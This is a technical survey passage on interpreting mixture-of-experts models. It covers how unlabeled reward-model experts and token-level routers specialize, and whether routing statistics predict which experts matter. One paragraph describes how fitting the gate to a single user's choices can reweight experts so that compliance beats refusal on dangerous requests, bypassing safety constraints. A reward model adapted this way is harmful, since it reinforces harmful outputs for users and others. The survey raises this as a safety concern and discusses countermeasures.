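Wang and colleagues propose three tests of increasing difficulty for unlabeled experts. The first, *coherence*, is whether the prompts an expert receives have something recognizable in common. The second, *correspondence*, is whether the expert behaves as that pattern suggests. The third, *composability*, is whether changing the gate can combine the experts into preferences the model never learned.

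A controlled test of coherence used pairs of replies to Reddit questions, with the source forums grouped into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models never saw the categories. After training, each of five experts was labeled with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it had the most weight. An expert's purity is the share of its top 50 *test* prompts that match this label.

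| | Accuracy (%) | Entropy of the weights | Correlation between experts | Purity (%) | Specialization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 72.9 | 0.996 | 0.59 | 60.8 | −0.4 |
| MiCRo | 72.6 | 1.000 | 0.53 | 50.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse MoE | 70.2 | 0.157 | 0.01 | 84.8 | 5.6 |

The entropies in the table show that the conventional model and MiCRo hardly route. With five experts, an entropy of 0.996 means that each weight stays close to 0.2, whatever the prompt. Sparse MoE also had at least one expert for every category, whereas the conventional model covered two-thirds of the categories on average and MiCRo covered 42%.

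The sparse gate made finer distinctions than the four labels did. It sent the electron question and a question about contact between Eastern and Western philosophy to different academic experts. For a question about why Norse paganism faded in the Marvel universe when Thor was actually around, it put a weight of 0.82 on the fiction expert and 0.18 on the humanities expert.

High purity is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert with random top prompts would still score about 41%. Purity also depends only on which prompts rank highest, not on how much the weights differ. In one run without any of the added terms, the gate ranked prompts by topic well enough to reach 74% purity, but its weights were almost even. The highest purity in any run, 92%, came from a model that had mostly collapsed onto one expert. An auditor who sees a high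 purity score should also check the entropy of the weights, both for single prompts and on average.

The same tendency toward even weights may occur in robotics. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used people's comparisons of robot movements to train a gate over four reward experts. They suggest that the weights become nearly uniform on tasks where annotators agree, because separate experts then have little to learn.

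### Correspondence: whether an expert behaves as its prompts suggest

A gate could sort prompts by topic and send them to experts that all judge the same way. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared each expert's accuracy on its own category with the average accuracy of all five experts on that category. The table lists the difference as the specialization score. The sparse experts were 5.6 points more accurate than average on their own categories, while the conventional experts were no better than average.

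The averages hide a mismatch between the experts the gate favors and the experts that are most accurate. In one run for which Wang and colleagues published every expert's accuracy, the expert that received most of the fiction questions was also the most accurate on academic questions. It scored 69.5% on them, compared with 65.8% and 67.6% for the two academic experts, yet it got only 24% of the weight there. The same expert was also best on professional questions, where another expert got more than half the weight. Wang and colleagues trace much of the overall loss in accuracy to this mismatch. Compared with a single reward model, the sparse version lost 7.1 points on academic questions and 4.4 on professional ones, but almost nothing on cooking, and it gained slightly on fiction. A large gate weight therefore shows where the model sends a prompt, but the chosen expert may not be the best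 judge of it.

The evidence so far is observational. Wang and colleagues tested the experts causally by changing their weights. They trained ten-expert models on RPR and wrote the desired criterion, such as clarity or humor, into each training prompt. For each criterion, they picked the expert whose top 100 prompts mentioned it most often. At test time, they removed the criterion from the prompt, set that expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and scaled the other weights to fit.

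They counted two kinds of change, using the model with the target expert switched off as the baseline. A wanted flip is a pair that the baseline ranks wrongly and the changed model ranks correctly. An unwanted flip is the reverse. If the baseline misranks 40 of 100 pairs, and the changed model corrects 25 of those but misranks 6 of the other 60, the wanted rate is 62.5% and the unwanted rate is 10%. Both rates matter because an intervention that reversed rankings at random would also produce many wanted flips.

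Sparse MoE's wanted flip rate rose steadily with the target expert's weight and exceeded 60% at full weight. Averaged over the four weights and 17 criteria, it was 4.2 points higher than the strongest alternative's. Wang and colleagues describe the rate of unwanted flips as low. The conventional model responded much more weakly to changes in weight, as expected when the experts mostly agree.

This is good evidence that the sparse experts judge responses differently from one another. The evidence that the gate's weights show which expert applies which criterion is weaker, because raising the weight of randomly chosen experts in the sparse MoE also changed many preferences. Picking experts by their top prompts did better than picking at random, so the gate's weights do contain some information about the experts. The comparison between models is also somewhat biased toward the sparse one, because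 its gate often gives one expert nearly all the weight in normal use, whereas a weight of 1 is far outside anything the conventional gate produces.

### What the experts turned out to be

The controlled tests had known categories to recover. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained a 20-expert model on a sample from a collection of about 700,000 preference pairs. For each expert, a language model read the 20 prompts where that expert had the most weight and wrote a one-line description of what they shared. A second language model then judged whether each of 200 test prompts fitted the description. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the gate's weights. Specialization compares an expert with the average expert on the tenth of test prompts where that expert's weight was highest.

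| Expert | What its top prompts have in common | Fidelity | Specialization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Competition mathematics | 0.42 | 32.0 |
| 6 | Procedural tasks with numbers or lists | 0.51 | 26.0 |
| 0 | Advice or feedback on a personal, professional or academic challenge | 0.43 | 22.1 |
| 11 | Technical advice on software and IT | −0.19 | 19.5 |
| 5 | Harmful, illegal or policy-violating requests | 0.43 | 8.0 |
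| 18 | Illegal, harmful or unethical requests | 0.36 | 6.8 |
| 17 | Questions with a factual error or impossible premise | 0.30 | 3.9 |
| 13 | Illegal, harmful or sexually explicit requests | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The other twelve descriptions also name topics and tasks, such as writing code, summarizing a text, legal advice and fixing a problem in the kitchen. None of the 20 names a value. A large weight on expert 13 indicates that the gate treats a request as harmful, but not whether the expert rates a refusal, a warning or a detailed answer highest. An auditor can read values from this gate only indirectly, by finding out how each expert rates responses to its kind of prompt.

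The descriptions are loose even as accounts of the prompts. Their average fidelity was 0.38, a correlation that explains only about 14% of the variation in the weights. That was still higher than the scores for the conventional model (0.29), MiCRo (0.15), and two reward models built on SAE features (0.09 and 0.21). Expert 11 has a specialty that its description missed. Its fidelity was negative, so prompts that fit the description tended to get *less* weight on that expert, yet it was nearly 20 points more accurate than average on the prompts it did receive.

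Human raters broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Five annotators looked at the top ten prompts for five experts from each model and found the sparse model's groups the most coherent. They also rated its descriptions highest, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Three of the experts in the table share nearly the same description. The gate's weights on experts 5 and 18 had a correlation of 0.96 across prompts, so these two experts almost always receive the same requests. The training terms allow this because the diversity term penalizes experts that *score* alike, and nothing penalizes experts that receive the same prompts. Two experts that receive the same harmful requests but score the answers differently may well reflect different attitudes to those requests. An auditor of values would want to know about that difference, but a description based on prompts cannot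 reveal it.

The model with the more readable gate had an overall accuracy of 83.8% on this data, about one point below the conventional model (84.8%) and slightly above a single reward model (83.5%).

### Describing experts by their judgments

Much the same group addressed the missing half of the picture two months later. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, argue that routing weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses. They rank pairs of responses by a quantity that they call contribution contrast:

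$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big|\,r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\,\big|$$

Each contribution is the absolute value of the product of weight and score difference, the same product that explains ArmoRM's rankings. The three training terms also apply to these contributions instead of to the weights and score gaps. For each expert, a language model then reads the ten pairs with the largest contrast, is told which response the expert favored, and describes the pattern.

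The descriptions come closer to values. One expert ranks detailed explanations above refusals or deflections. Another ranks correcting a false premise above accepting it. In a model trained on Reddit data, one expert ranks blunt, sardonic humor above polite replies. Many of the other descriptions still concern format or topic. Three of the 20 experts in the model trained on the larger dataset have the same description, exact adherence to output-format constraints.

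*Beyond Routing Weights* shows, on Reddit data, that an expert's top prompts can reveal little about its judgments. When the researchers picked an expert's most typical examples by routing weight, the expert agreed with the full model on 61.6% of them and with the human choice on 52.2%, barely better than chance. With the new method, the figures were 92.9% and 85.1%. Part of the gap comes from training, because the two sets of figures come from different models. Within a single model trained for the new method, agreement with the full model was 77.9% on examples picked by routing weight and 93.4% on those picked by the new method. Some of that remaining gap comes from the selection method itself, since an expert is likely to agree with the full model on pairs where it contributes a lot.

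In a stricter test, the researchers removed each expert and checked how often the model's decision changed on the examples where that expert contributed most. With the new method, the decision changed on 7.2% of these examples for the Reddit data and 1.3% for the larger dataset, so the remaining experts usually produce the same decision. A description may therefore state an expert's preference accurately without explaining why the model decided as it did. The researchers say their metrics can't establish that a description is complete or that the experts match real, separate dimensions of preference.

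### Gates in mixtures that write the answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model first. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, extend it to several experts that each write answers, again without telling any expert what to specialize in. Their training method computes each expert's responsibility for a recorded choice:

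$$q_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $w_k$ is the expert's weight and $\sigma_k$ is the probability the expert gives to the response the person chose. The weights then move toward the responsibilities. Unlike a gate that takes only the prompt as input, a responsibility depends on the two responses and the person's choice, so in principle it could indicate which expert's preferences best explain a particular judgment.

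In practice the responsibilities revealed little. Bohne and colleagues trained three experts to write movie reviews, using preferences based on positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. The responsibilities started at one-third each and ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Three experts that assigned probabilities of 62%, 68% and 70% to the chosen response would produce those numbers. The experts' writing differed more than someone looking only at the responsibilities would expect, with one scoring 0.72 for sentiment and another 0.62.

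A second version has a gate that depends on the prompt, with one expert for movie reviews and one for book reviews. Bohne and colleagues first trained this gate to classify labeled movie and book prompts, which it did correctly about 65% of the time. It distinguishes the topics because they trained it to, and both experts serve the same goal, a positive review. These gates reveal even less about values than those in sparse MoE, though the experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and larger models might separate more clearly.

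### Composability: fitting the gate to one person

One reason for learning separate experts is to serve people with different preferences. Instead of retraining a reward model for each user, a developer can freeze the experts and adjust only the gate. Shen and colleagues do this with the Hedge algorithm, which raises the weight of experts that predicted the user's choices well, and Wang and colleagues adopt the same method. For each example, the algorithm computes target weights from the current weights $\pi_k$ and the probability $p_k$ that each expert gave to the user's choice:

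$$\pi_k^{\text{target}} = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

The gate then trains toward these targets. Wang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001, which raises each probability to the power of 1,000. If two experts have equal weights and assign the user's choice probabilities of 60% and 61%, the second gets nearly all of the target weight. The adapted gate learns which expert assigned the highest probability to the user's choices, even if the margin was tiny, so the new weights are a poor measure of how strongly the user holds any particular preference.

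Reweighting existing experts worked well for adapting sparse MoE to new preferences. Wang and colleagues took models trained on general preferences and adapted them to seven RPR criteria with 50 examples each. Sparse MoE's accuracy rose 25.8 points, from 46.3% to 72.1%, while the conventional model's rose 9.6 points, to 53.5%. Both used the same gate design and algorithm, so the difference comes from the experts. The largest gain was on humor, where sparse MoE went from 30% to 81%. Because it started below 50%, the general model usually preferred the *less* funny response, and reweighting its experts was enough to reverse this. Just five examples gave a gain of about 14 points.

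ArmoRM, whose experts have names, gained only 0.6 points and ended at 42.9%. Its scores can still reflect these criteria, since Shen and colleagues measured 84% for ArmoRM on an overlapping set of nine when the prompt stated the wanted criterion. Whether a gate's experts have readable labels seems to be separate from whether the gate can adapt.

The advantage of sparse experts varied with the training data. With a different frozen model, sparse MoE gained 36.1 points and the conventional model gained 21.5. When both trained on votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, sparse MoE gained 21.8 points and the conventional model gained 16.4, but their final accuracies were almost equal, at 79.2% and 78.7%. For five simulated users, sparse MoE gained 2.5 points while the conventional model lost 0.7.

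Wang and colleagues also looked at which expert's weight rose most after adaptation. For factual accuracy it was the expert on summarizing and extracting information from a text, and for teaching quality it was the expert on advice and feedback, both of which make sense. For innovativeness it was an expert on questions with errors or absurd premises, which is harder to explain except in hindsight. These descriptions come from the prompts that the original gate sent to each expert, but adaptation changes where prompts go, so an auditor would have to describe the experts again for each adapted gate.

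Adaptation can also undo protections that users share. Wang and colleagues warn that fitting a reward model closely to one person could bypass fairness and safety constraints and reinforce harmful behavior or addictive use. This could happen because nothing in the formula protects the weight of an expert that favors caution. Suppose that, on a dangerous request, one expert prefers a refusal by 2 points and another prefers compliance by 1 point. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the refusal wins by 1.4 points. If a user's choices shift the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, compliance wins by 0.4 points, though neither expert has changed.

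Shen and colleagues raise the related concern that experts trained without labels may pick up harmful preferences. They propose testing each expert on safety datasets, masking any that scores responses people rejected unusually high, and having people read the answers each expert scores highest. These checks would catch a harmful expert before anyone adapts the gate, but they would miss the case above if both experts passed, because the harm comes from the new weights. A developer who offers personal gates would have to retest the whole reward model on safety data for each gate, or set a minimum weight for the experts that favor caution, which requires knowing which experts those are.

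## What token-level routers respond to, and what their statistics fail to predict

Token-level routers make far more choices than the gates in reward models, so researchers usually study them in bulk. They run a lot of text through the model, log which experts each layer selects for each token, and compare the counts across topics, languages or words. Experiments that remove experts provide little evidence that the most frequently selected experts matter most.

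*OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open language model of the same name, defines a simple measure for such comparisons. For an expert $E$ and a domain $D$, such as computer code, it is the share of the domain's tokens for which the router selects that expert:

$$\text{specialization}(E, D) = \frac{N_{E,D}}{N_D}$$

Each OLMoE layer has 64 experts and runs eight of them per token, so a router that ignored the domain and spread the load evenly would send 12.5% of tokens to each expert. If an expert processes 3,000 out of 10,000 code tokens, its share is 30%, well above chance. The same share can be calculated for a single word instead of a domain. In these counts, an expert that barely made the top eight counts as much as one that received most of the weight, so some researchers average the routing weights instead.

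### Topics, syntax and single words

Mixtral is a model with eight experts per layer, two of which run for each token. In an influential early paper, *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that had specialized in fields such as mathematics or biology. They counted how often each expert was selected in the first, middle and last layers on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from different sources. The counts were very similar for physics-style papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

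Syntax seemed to matter more than topic. The tokens in a word such as "self" in Python often went to the same expert, as did the indentation in code. In the middle layer, neighboring tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. But the evidence for syntax is weaker than the evidence against topics, because much of it comes from a few excerpts in which Jiang and colleagues colored each token by its expert.

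*RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the topic test on about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile and again finds little sign that experts correspond to these parts. This may be because each expert handles many narrow domains, which are spread across all of the parts.

OLMoE's router, by contrast, does respond to the source of a text. One expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers, while the load was much more even on general web text. The same measure applied to Mixtral gave shares close to chance in every layer, so the difference comes from the models, not the measure. *OLMoE* suggests that Mixtral's experts probably started as copies of one ordinary network, which may have limited how far they could diverge, while OLMoE's experts started from scratch.

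A router that seems to choose experts by topic may be responding to certain words. In one of OLMoE's middle layers, a single expert was the first choice for 98% of occurrences of "Jesus", 81% of "pray" and 80% of "Quran". Another was the first choice for 91% of occurrences of "brother" and 72% of "father". The same layer often sends arXiv papers and GitHub code to the same experts, and one of these favors units and measurements, which are common in both. In later layers, the choice of expert depends more on the word the model is about to predict than on the word it has just read.

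In OLMoE, at least, most of the routing pattern was in place before any training on how the model should behave. After 1% of its initial training, up to about 60% of the experts selected for a token were already the ones the finished model would select, and after 40%, up to about 80% were. The overall pattern of expert use stayed about the same when the developers later trained the model to follow instructions and match human preferences.

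In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMoE and two other models and reached almost the opposite conclusion about topics. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains and listed the experts with the highest average routing weight in each. To compare two domains, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.87, which for lists of eight means that a typical pair of domains shares seven or all eight experts. They call this shared group a standing committee.

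Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Except where they state otherwise, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end in similar ways, so the overlap could come from the test's format. OLMoE's counts include every token of a text, so they reflect far more of its vocabulary.

### Languages and layers

Comparing languages avoids one problem with comparing topics, because a translation keeps the content fixed. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same passages in many languages through four models, including OLMoE. They averaged the routing weights over each passage's tokens, then measured how far each language's averages diverged from the English ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

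The divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. This fits earlier work on ordinary language models, in which the outer layers convert between a particular language and a representation that many languages share. The pattern was clearest in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Bambara, which all the models handle poorly, stayed far from English throughout. Models scored higher on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlations between divergence and accuracy were −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and −0.40 to −0.60 in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports a similar division between layers, and adds that languages with little training data depend more on experts that only they use.

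For subjects, the pattern was reversed but weaker, with mathematical and medical texts diverging from general text most in the middle layers. A researcher may therefore see sorting by language or some sorting by subject, depending on whether they examine only the outer layers or the middle ones.

Bandarkar and colleagues also tested whether the records could guide an intervention. They found experts that the router selected much more often for English mathematics problems than for general text, and raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B, but accuracy in English fell slightly in all three. The gains were small and required tuning for each model. They also depended on using the layers identified from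 the records, because intervening slightly outside those layers made accuracy worse.

### Narrow tasks or broad domains

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than in subjects or particular words. One OLMoE expert, for instance, closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes the names of chemicals. To find an expert's task, they multiplied its routing weight by the length of its output vector and collected the 20 passages where this product peaked highest. As in the work on unlabeled reward experts, one language model wrote a short description from these passages and a second tested it.

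The second model had to distinguish ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The descriptions fall into four broad roles, none of which is a value: building words, continuing sentences, supplying subject knowledge, and keeping formats valid.

Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to fit the experts' descriptions. In the phrase "the elephant in the room", for example, they would expect the right expert to activate on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on sentences written for other experts. They describe this as causal evidence, but the method only calculates how much each expert adds directly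 to a word's score during an ordinary run. They did not remove the expert to see whether the model would still predict "room".

They also sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In the later layers, the experts looked far more specialized with 5,000 groups than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. A higher score for finer groups would be likely in any case, because merging groups can only reduce such a score, but the size of the gap is still informative.

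Do, Le and Tran (2026) conclude in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* that they do. They scored each expert on how often it runs in a domain and how strongly it favors the tokens that matter most to the model's predictions there. They then tripled the routing weight of the top-scoring mathematics expert in each of ten models, and all ten did better on a sample of mathematics questions, by 3% to 45%.

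Such an improvement shows that the expert is special only if boosting a different one would have helped less. The main results compare the boosted models with the originals, with another steering method and with fine-tuning, but not with models in which a random expert got the same boost. Two further tests on GPT-OSS-20B also raise doubts. The original model answered 76.4% of biology questions correctly, and boosting the top 20 biology experts raised this to 78.7%. But boosting only the top five, which should be the most specialized, lowered it to 73.6%. Cutting the weights of the 20 experts to a tenth gave 77.0%, the same as multiplying them by ten.

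The largest gain on this benchmark is also hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B's score on chemistry questions rose from 50.2% to 79.2% with Do and colleagues' method, to 78.0% with the other steering method, and to 79.8% with fine-tuning. Because three such different changes gave nearly the same result, the original model's low score probably had some cause other than too little use of its chemistry experts.

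An expert can have a narrow task and also belong to a domain. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets will run far more often on mathematics papers than on novels, so it will show up as a mathematics expert in a count by domain.

### What the router has to go on

All these results become easier to reconcile given that a router's scores are linear in the activation $x$. If $W$ is the matrix of the experts' learned vectors, then the scores for two tokens $a$ and $b$ can't differ by more than a fixed multiple of the difference between their activations:

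$$\lVert W x_a - W x_b \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x_a - x_b \rVert$$

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) derive a tighter version of this bound and check it on five models. Tokens with similar activations get similar scores and so tend to go to the same experts, but tokens with very different activations can also go to the same experts. An activation reflects the word, its context, the language and the likely next word, so routing can correlate with any of these, depending on how a researcher groups the text. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about daily life or programming, but to increasingly different ones in later layers.

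The researchers also found that routing often doesn't match what a person would consider similar. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same overlap as solutions to different problems by the same model.

The routing of a prompt also doesn't reliably predict the routing of the answer. In the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them, but the patterns separated once the model began to answer the question. When the researchers kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but its loss on answers rose substantially.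 An auditor who logs routing only for the prompt could conclude that the other 20 experts in each of those layers are unnecessary, when the model needs them to write its answers.

### Does a heavily used expert matter more?

Developers who want to shrink a mixture-of-experts model often rank its experts by a routing statistic and delete the lowest-ranked ones. An auditor who looks for important experts among the most heavily used ones also assumes that routing statistics show which experts matter. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested this assumption directly on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

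They calculated four statistics for each expert over a body of text: how often the router selects it, its average routing weight when selected, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. They tested each statistic at five layers in each model, which gives 60 combinations, or cells. For each cell they sampled 200 token positions from a set of Wikipedia articles and did the following at each one:

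1. They ranked the experts active at that position by the statistic.
2. They set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and recorded how much the model's loss on the next token rose.
3. They restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-ranked one.

If the statistic measures importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should do more damage. Engmann and colleagues summarized the difference as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. Because 20 tests per model would produce some false positives by chance, they required a p-value below 0.0025 on a standard t-test. They also required the same result from the Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

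None of the 60 cells passed. The table summarizes the published results by statistic, with the averages calculated from the individual cells.

| Statistic | Average $d$ | Cells with positive $d$ | Largest $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the router selects the expert | 0.03 | 10 of 15 | 0.16 |
| Average routing weight when selected | 0.01 | 8 of 15 | 0.13 |
| Size of activations | 0.06 | 14 of 15 | 0.16 |
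| Variation in activations | 0.06 | 12 of 15 | 0.22 |

Engmann and colleagues say the signs of the effects are inconsistent, as they would be if there were no effect. That describes the two routing statistics well. The effects for the two activation statistics are mostly positive, so these statistics may contain a little information about importance, though the cells aren't independent and the counts may exaggerate the pattern. Even if the effect is real, an average $d$ of 0.06 means the highest-ranked expert would matter more at only slightly over half of the positions.

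A repeat of the experiment checked whether the method could detect anything, using each expert's routing weight *at that particular token* instead of its average over the whole text. In OLMoE's last layer, $d$ was 0.231 with a p-value of 0.0013, below the threshold of 0.01 for this smaller set of tests. If the differences followed a bell curve, the expert with the highest weight would matter more than the one with the lowest at about 59% of positions. The other two models showed no such effect at any layer.

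This one positive result is less secure than the paper suggests. Its p-value on the Wilcoxon test was 0.019, above the threshold of 0.01. The strongest of the 60 cells, variation in activations in Qwen's last layer, had a nearly identical $d$ of 0.222 and also passed the t-test, but the researchers dismissed it as noise because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The same rule would exclude the OLMoE result. The OLMoE effect did generally grow with depth, from −0.11 in the first layer to 0.16 in the twelfth and 0.23 in the last, which supports the finding. But even a token's own routing weight only weakly predicts which expert matters for that token.

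### Why removing experts does so little

A second experiment suggests why the ranking makes so little difference. At 500 positions in OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed the active experts in one layer, starting with the one with the highest routing weight. The table shows the average rise in loss, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Seven of eight removed |
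|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.083 multiplies that probability by about 0.92, and a rise of 0.431 by about 0.65. In the early and middle layers, removing seven active experts and keeping only the one with the *lowest* weight does little harm, so the choice of which single expert to remove can hardly matter. Engmann and colleagues conclude that deleting experts by their routing statistics works in models like these because almost any method of choosing would work.

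Part of the reason is that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running activation that already contains the output of all earlier layers. When one layer contributes less than usual, the later layers still receive most of their normal input. Removing one expert from OLMoE's last layer changed that layer's output about 41 times as much as removing one from the first layer did, and there was no later layer to make up for the change. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen's outputs grew similarly without a comparable effect in the last layer.

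Engmann and colleagues call this redundancy, which could mean that the eight experts do overlapping work, so any one of them can stand in for the rest. It could also mean that the whole layer adds little for most tokens, in which case the experts could be dispensable even if they all do different work. Removing all eight would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment removed at most seven. *OLMoE* had suggested that the model's experts have little redundancy, because they specialize in different kinds of text and few pairs regularly run together. Those observations may be correct and still be of little use for predicting what happens when an expert is missing.

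Removing experts also affects a minority of tokens far more than the averages suggest. With seven experts removed from the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens, the probability of the correct token fell by at least 93%. Even in layer 9, that probability fell by at least half for the worst-affected 5%. A behavior that depends on a few decisive words could therefore change substantially without much effect on the average loss.

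### The earlier dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument about attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words in its input. As Engmann and colleagues summarize it, Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* showed that attention weights don't predict what happens when someone changes the corresponding words. The weights look like explanations because they are positive, sum to one and show how much a layer draws on each word. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found a related problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision. Some maps barely changed when the researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones.

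The comparison with routing is a good one because both kinds of weight multiply vectors that later layers process. In Qwen1.5-MoE, Engmann and colleagues found that an expert's routing weight predicted fairly well how far removing the expert would shift the layer's output, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 across experts. The size of that shift predicted the expert's importance for the model's final scores much less well, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.39 after the first layer and close to zero in the first layer. Much of what an expert contributes to its layer makes no difference to the model's prediction.

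Researchers can use a routing log to rule out every expert that the router didn't select, whereas a low attention weight still lets some information through. Neither routing weights nor attention weights are enough to identify which of the active components a decision depended on.

### How far the null result extends

With 200 positions per cell, each confidence interval is about ±0.14, so the audit can't exclude small effects. It covers one source of text and three fairly small models, all with many experts per layer. Mixtral, with only eight experts per layer, might behave differently. The audit measured damage by the loss on the next word of a Wikipedia article and didn't test whether removing an expert made the model less honest or less cautious.

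The audit also compares only experts active at the same token. Suppose one expert runs on 30% of tokens and another on 3%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.01 wherever it runs. The two are equally important each time they run, but deleting the first would do ten times as much damage in total. High use can therefore make an expert more important overall, even though it does not predict the expert's importance for a given decision.

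Removing whole groups of experts has clear effects. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* on Command A+, Cohere's open 218-billion-parameter model. For each of three languages and three abilities, they picked the 16 experts per layer that the router used most disproportionately for it, and recorded their predictions before removing anything. They then blocked the router from selecting those experts, so that others took their place. To count as a module, a group had to be one whose removal damaged its own language or ability more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it damaged any other.

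Only the Arabic group of experts passed the stricter of two statistical rules. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text, a measure of how poorly it predicts each token, from 8 to 49, and did much less harm to its performance in other languages. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and by 11 on a general reasoning test, though both figures are rough because the samples were small. Groups that the router used more disproportionately tended to have larger effects on their own area, but disproportionate use didn't predict whether the effects would stay within that area. The most widely shared experts were fairly dispensable, since removing up to 32 of them lowered accuracy on the reasoning test by only about 11 points. Salomone and colleagues didn't test any group related to safety.

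Forcing a router to select particular experts can also change what a model writes. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, recorded which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B uses for the colon in a clock time, such as 10:30. They then raised those experts' scores when the model had just read a colon in Python code. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters it wrote. Forcing random experts gave 2%. Forcing the clock-time experts for only the first four tokens still gave 60%, probably because each digit makes another digit more likely.

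Forcing the model to use its experts for Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as forcing random experts did, but their probability was still only 0.8%, and the text the model wrote hardly changed. For six of the nine topics tested, including medicine and emotion, forcing the experts had no reliable effect even on the probabilities.

The result also depended on how much weight the forced experts received. Athmaram and colleagues normally set this weight to about 0.96, whereas the model's own first choice typically gets about 0.42. When they set the weight of the religion experts to 0.42, religious words still became about 3.5 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared, although the same experts were still running. A log that lists only the selected experts would look the same at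 both weights.

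## Tracing a single routing decision back to features of the input

A routing log lists the experts that ran on a token, but not which features of the text led the router to select them. The last step of the decision is simple to analyze because the standard router in current open-weight models is linear, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). Tracing the router's scores back to concepts or words requires approximations, which become less accurate the further back a researcher goes.

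### Dividing the routing margin among features

The sign of the routing margin decides whether an expert runs, so the margin is the natural quantity to explain. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde write it as

$$m_i(x) = \ell_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

where $\ell_i$ is expert $i$'s score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among all the *other* experts. For an expert that runs, $\tau_i$ is the score of the runner-up, the best-scoring expert that the router left out. If the runner-up is expert $j$, a linear router gives $m_i = (w_i - w_j)\cdot x$.

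An SAE approximates $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_f$, each multiplied by the feature's strength $z_f$. With $b$ for the SAE's constant term and $e$ for whatever it fails to reconstruct, the margin becomes

$$m_i(x) = \sum_f c_f + (b + e)\cdot(w_i - w_j), \qquad c_f = z_f\; d_f\cdot(w_i - w_j)$$

A feature's contribution $c_f$ is its strength times the alignment of its direction with the difference between the two experts' router vectors. A feature that raises both experts' scores equally contributes nothing, however strong it is.

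Suppose a router picks one expert per token, three features are active, and the leftover terms are zero. The table shows how much each feature adds to the scores of experts P, Q and R.

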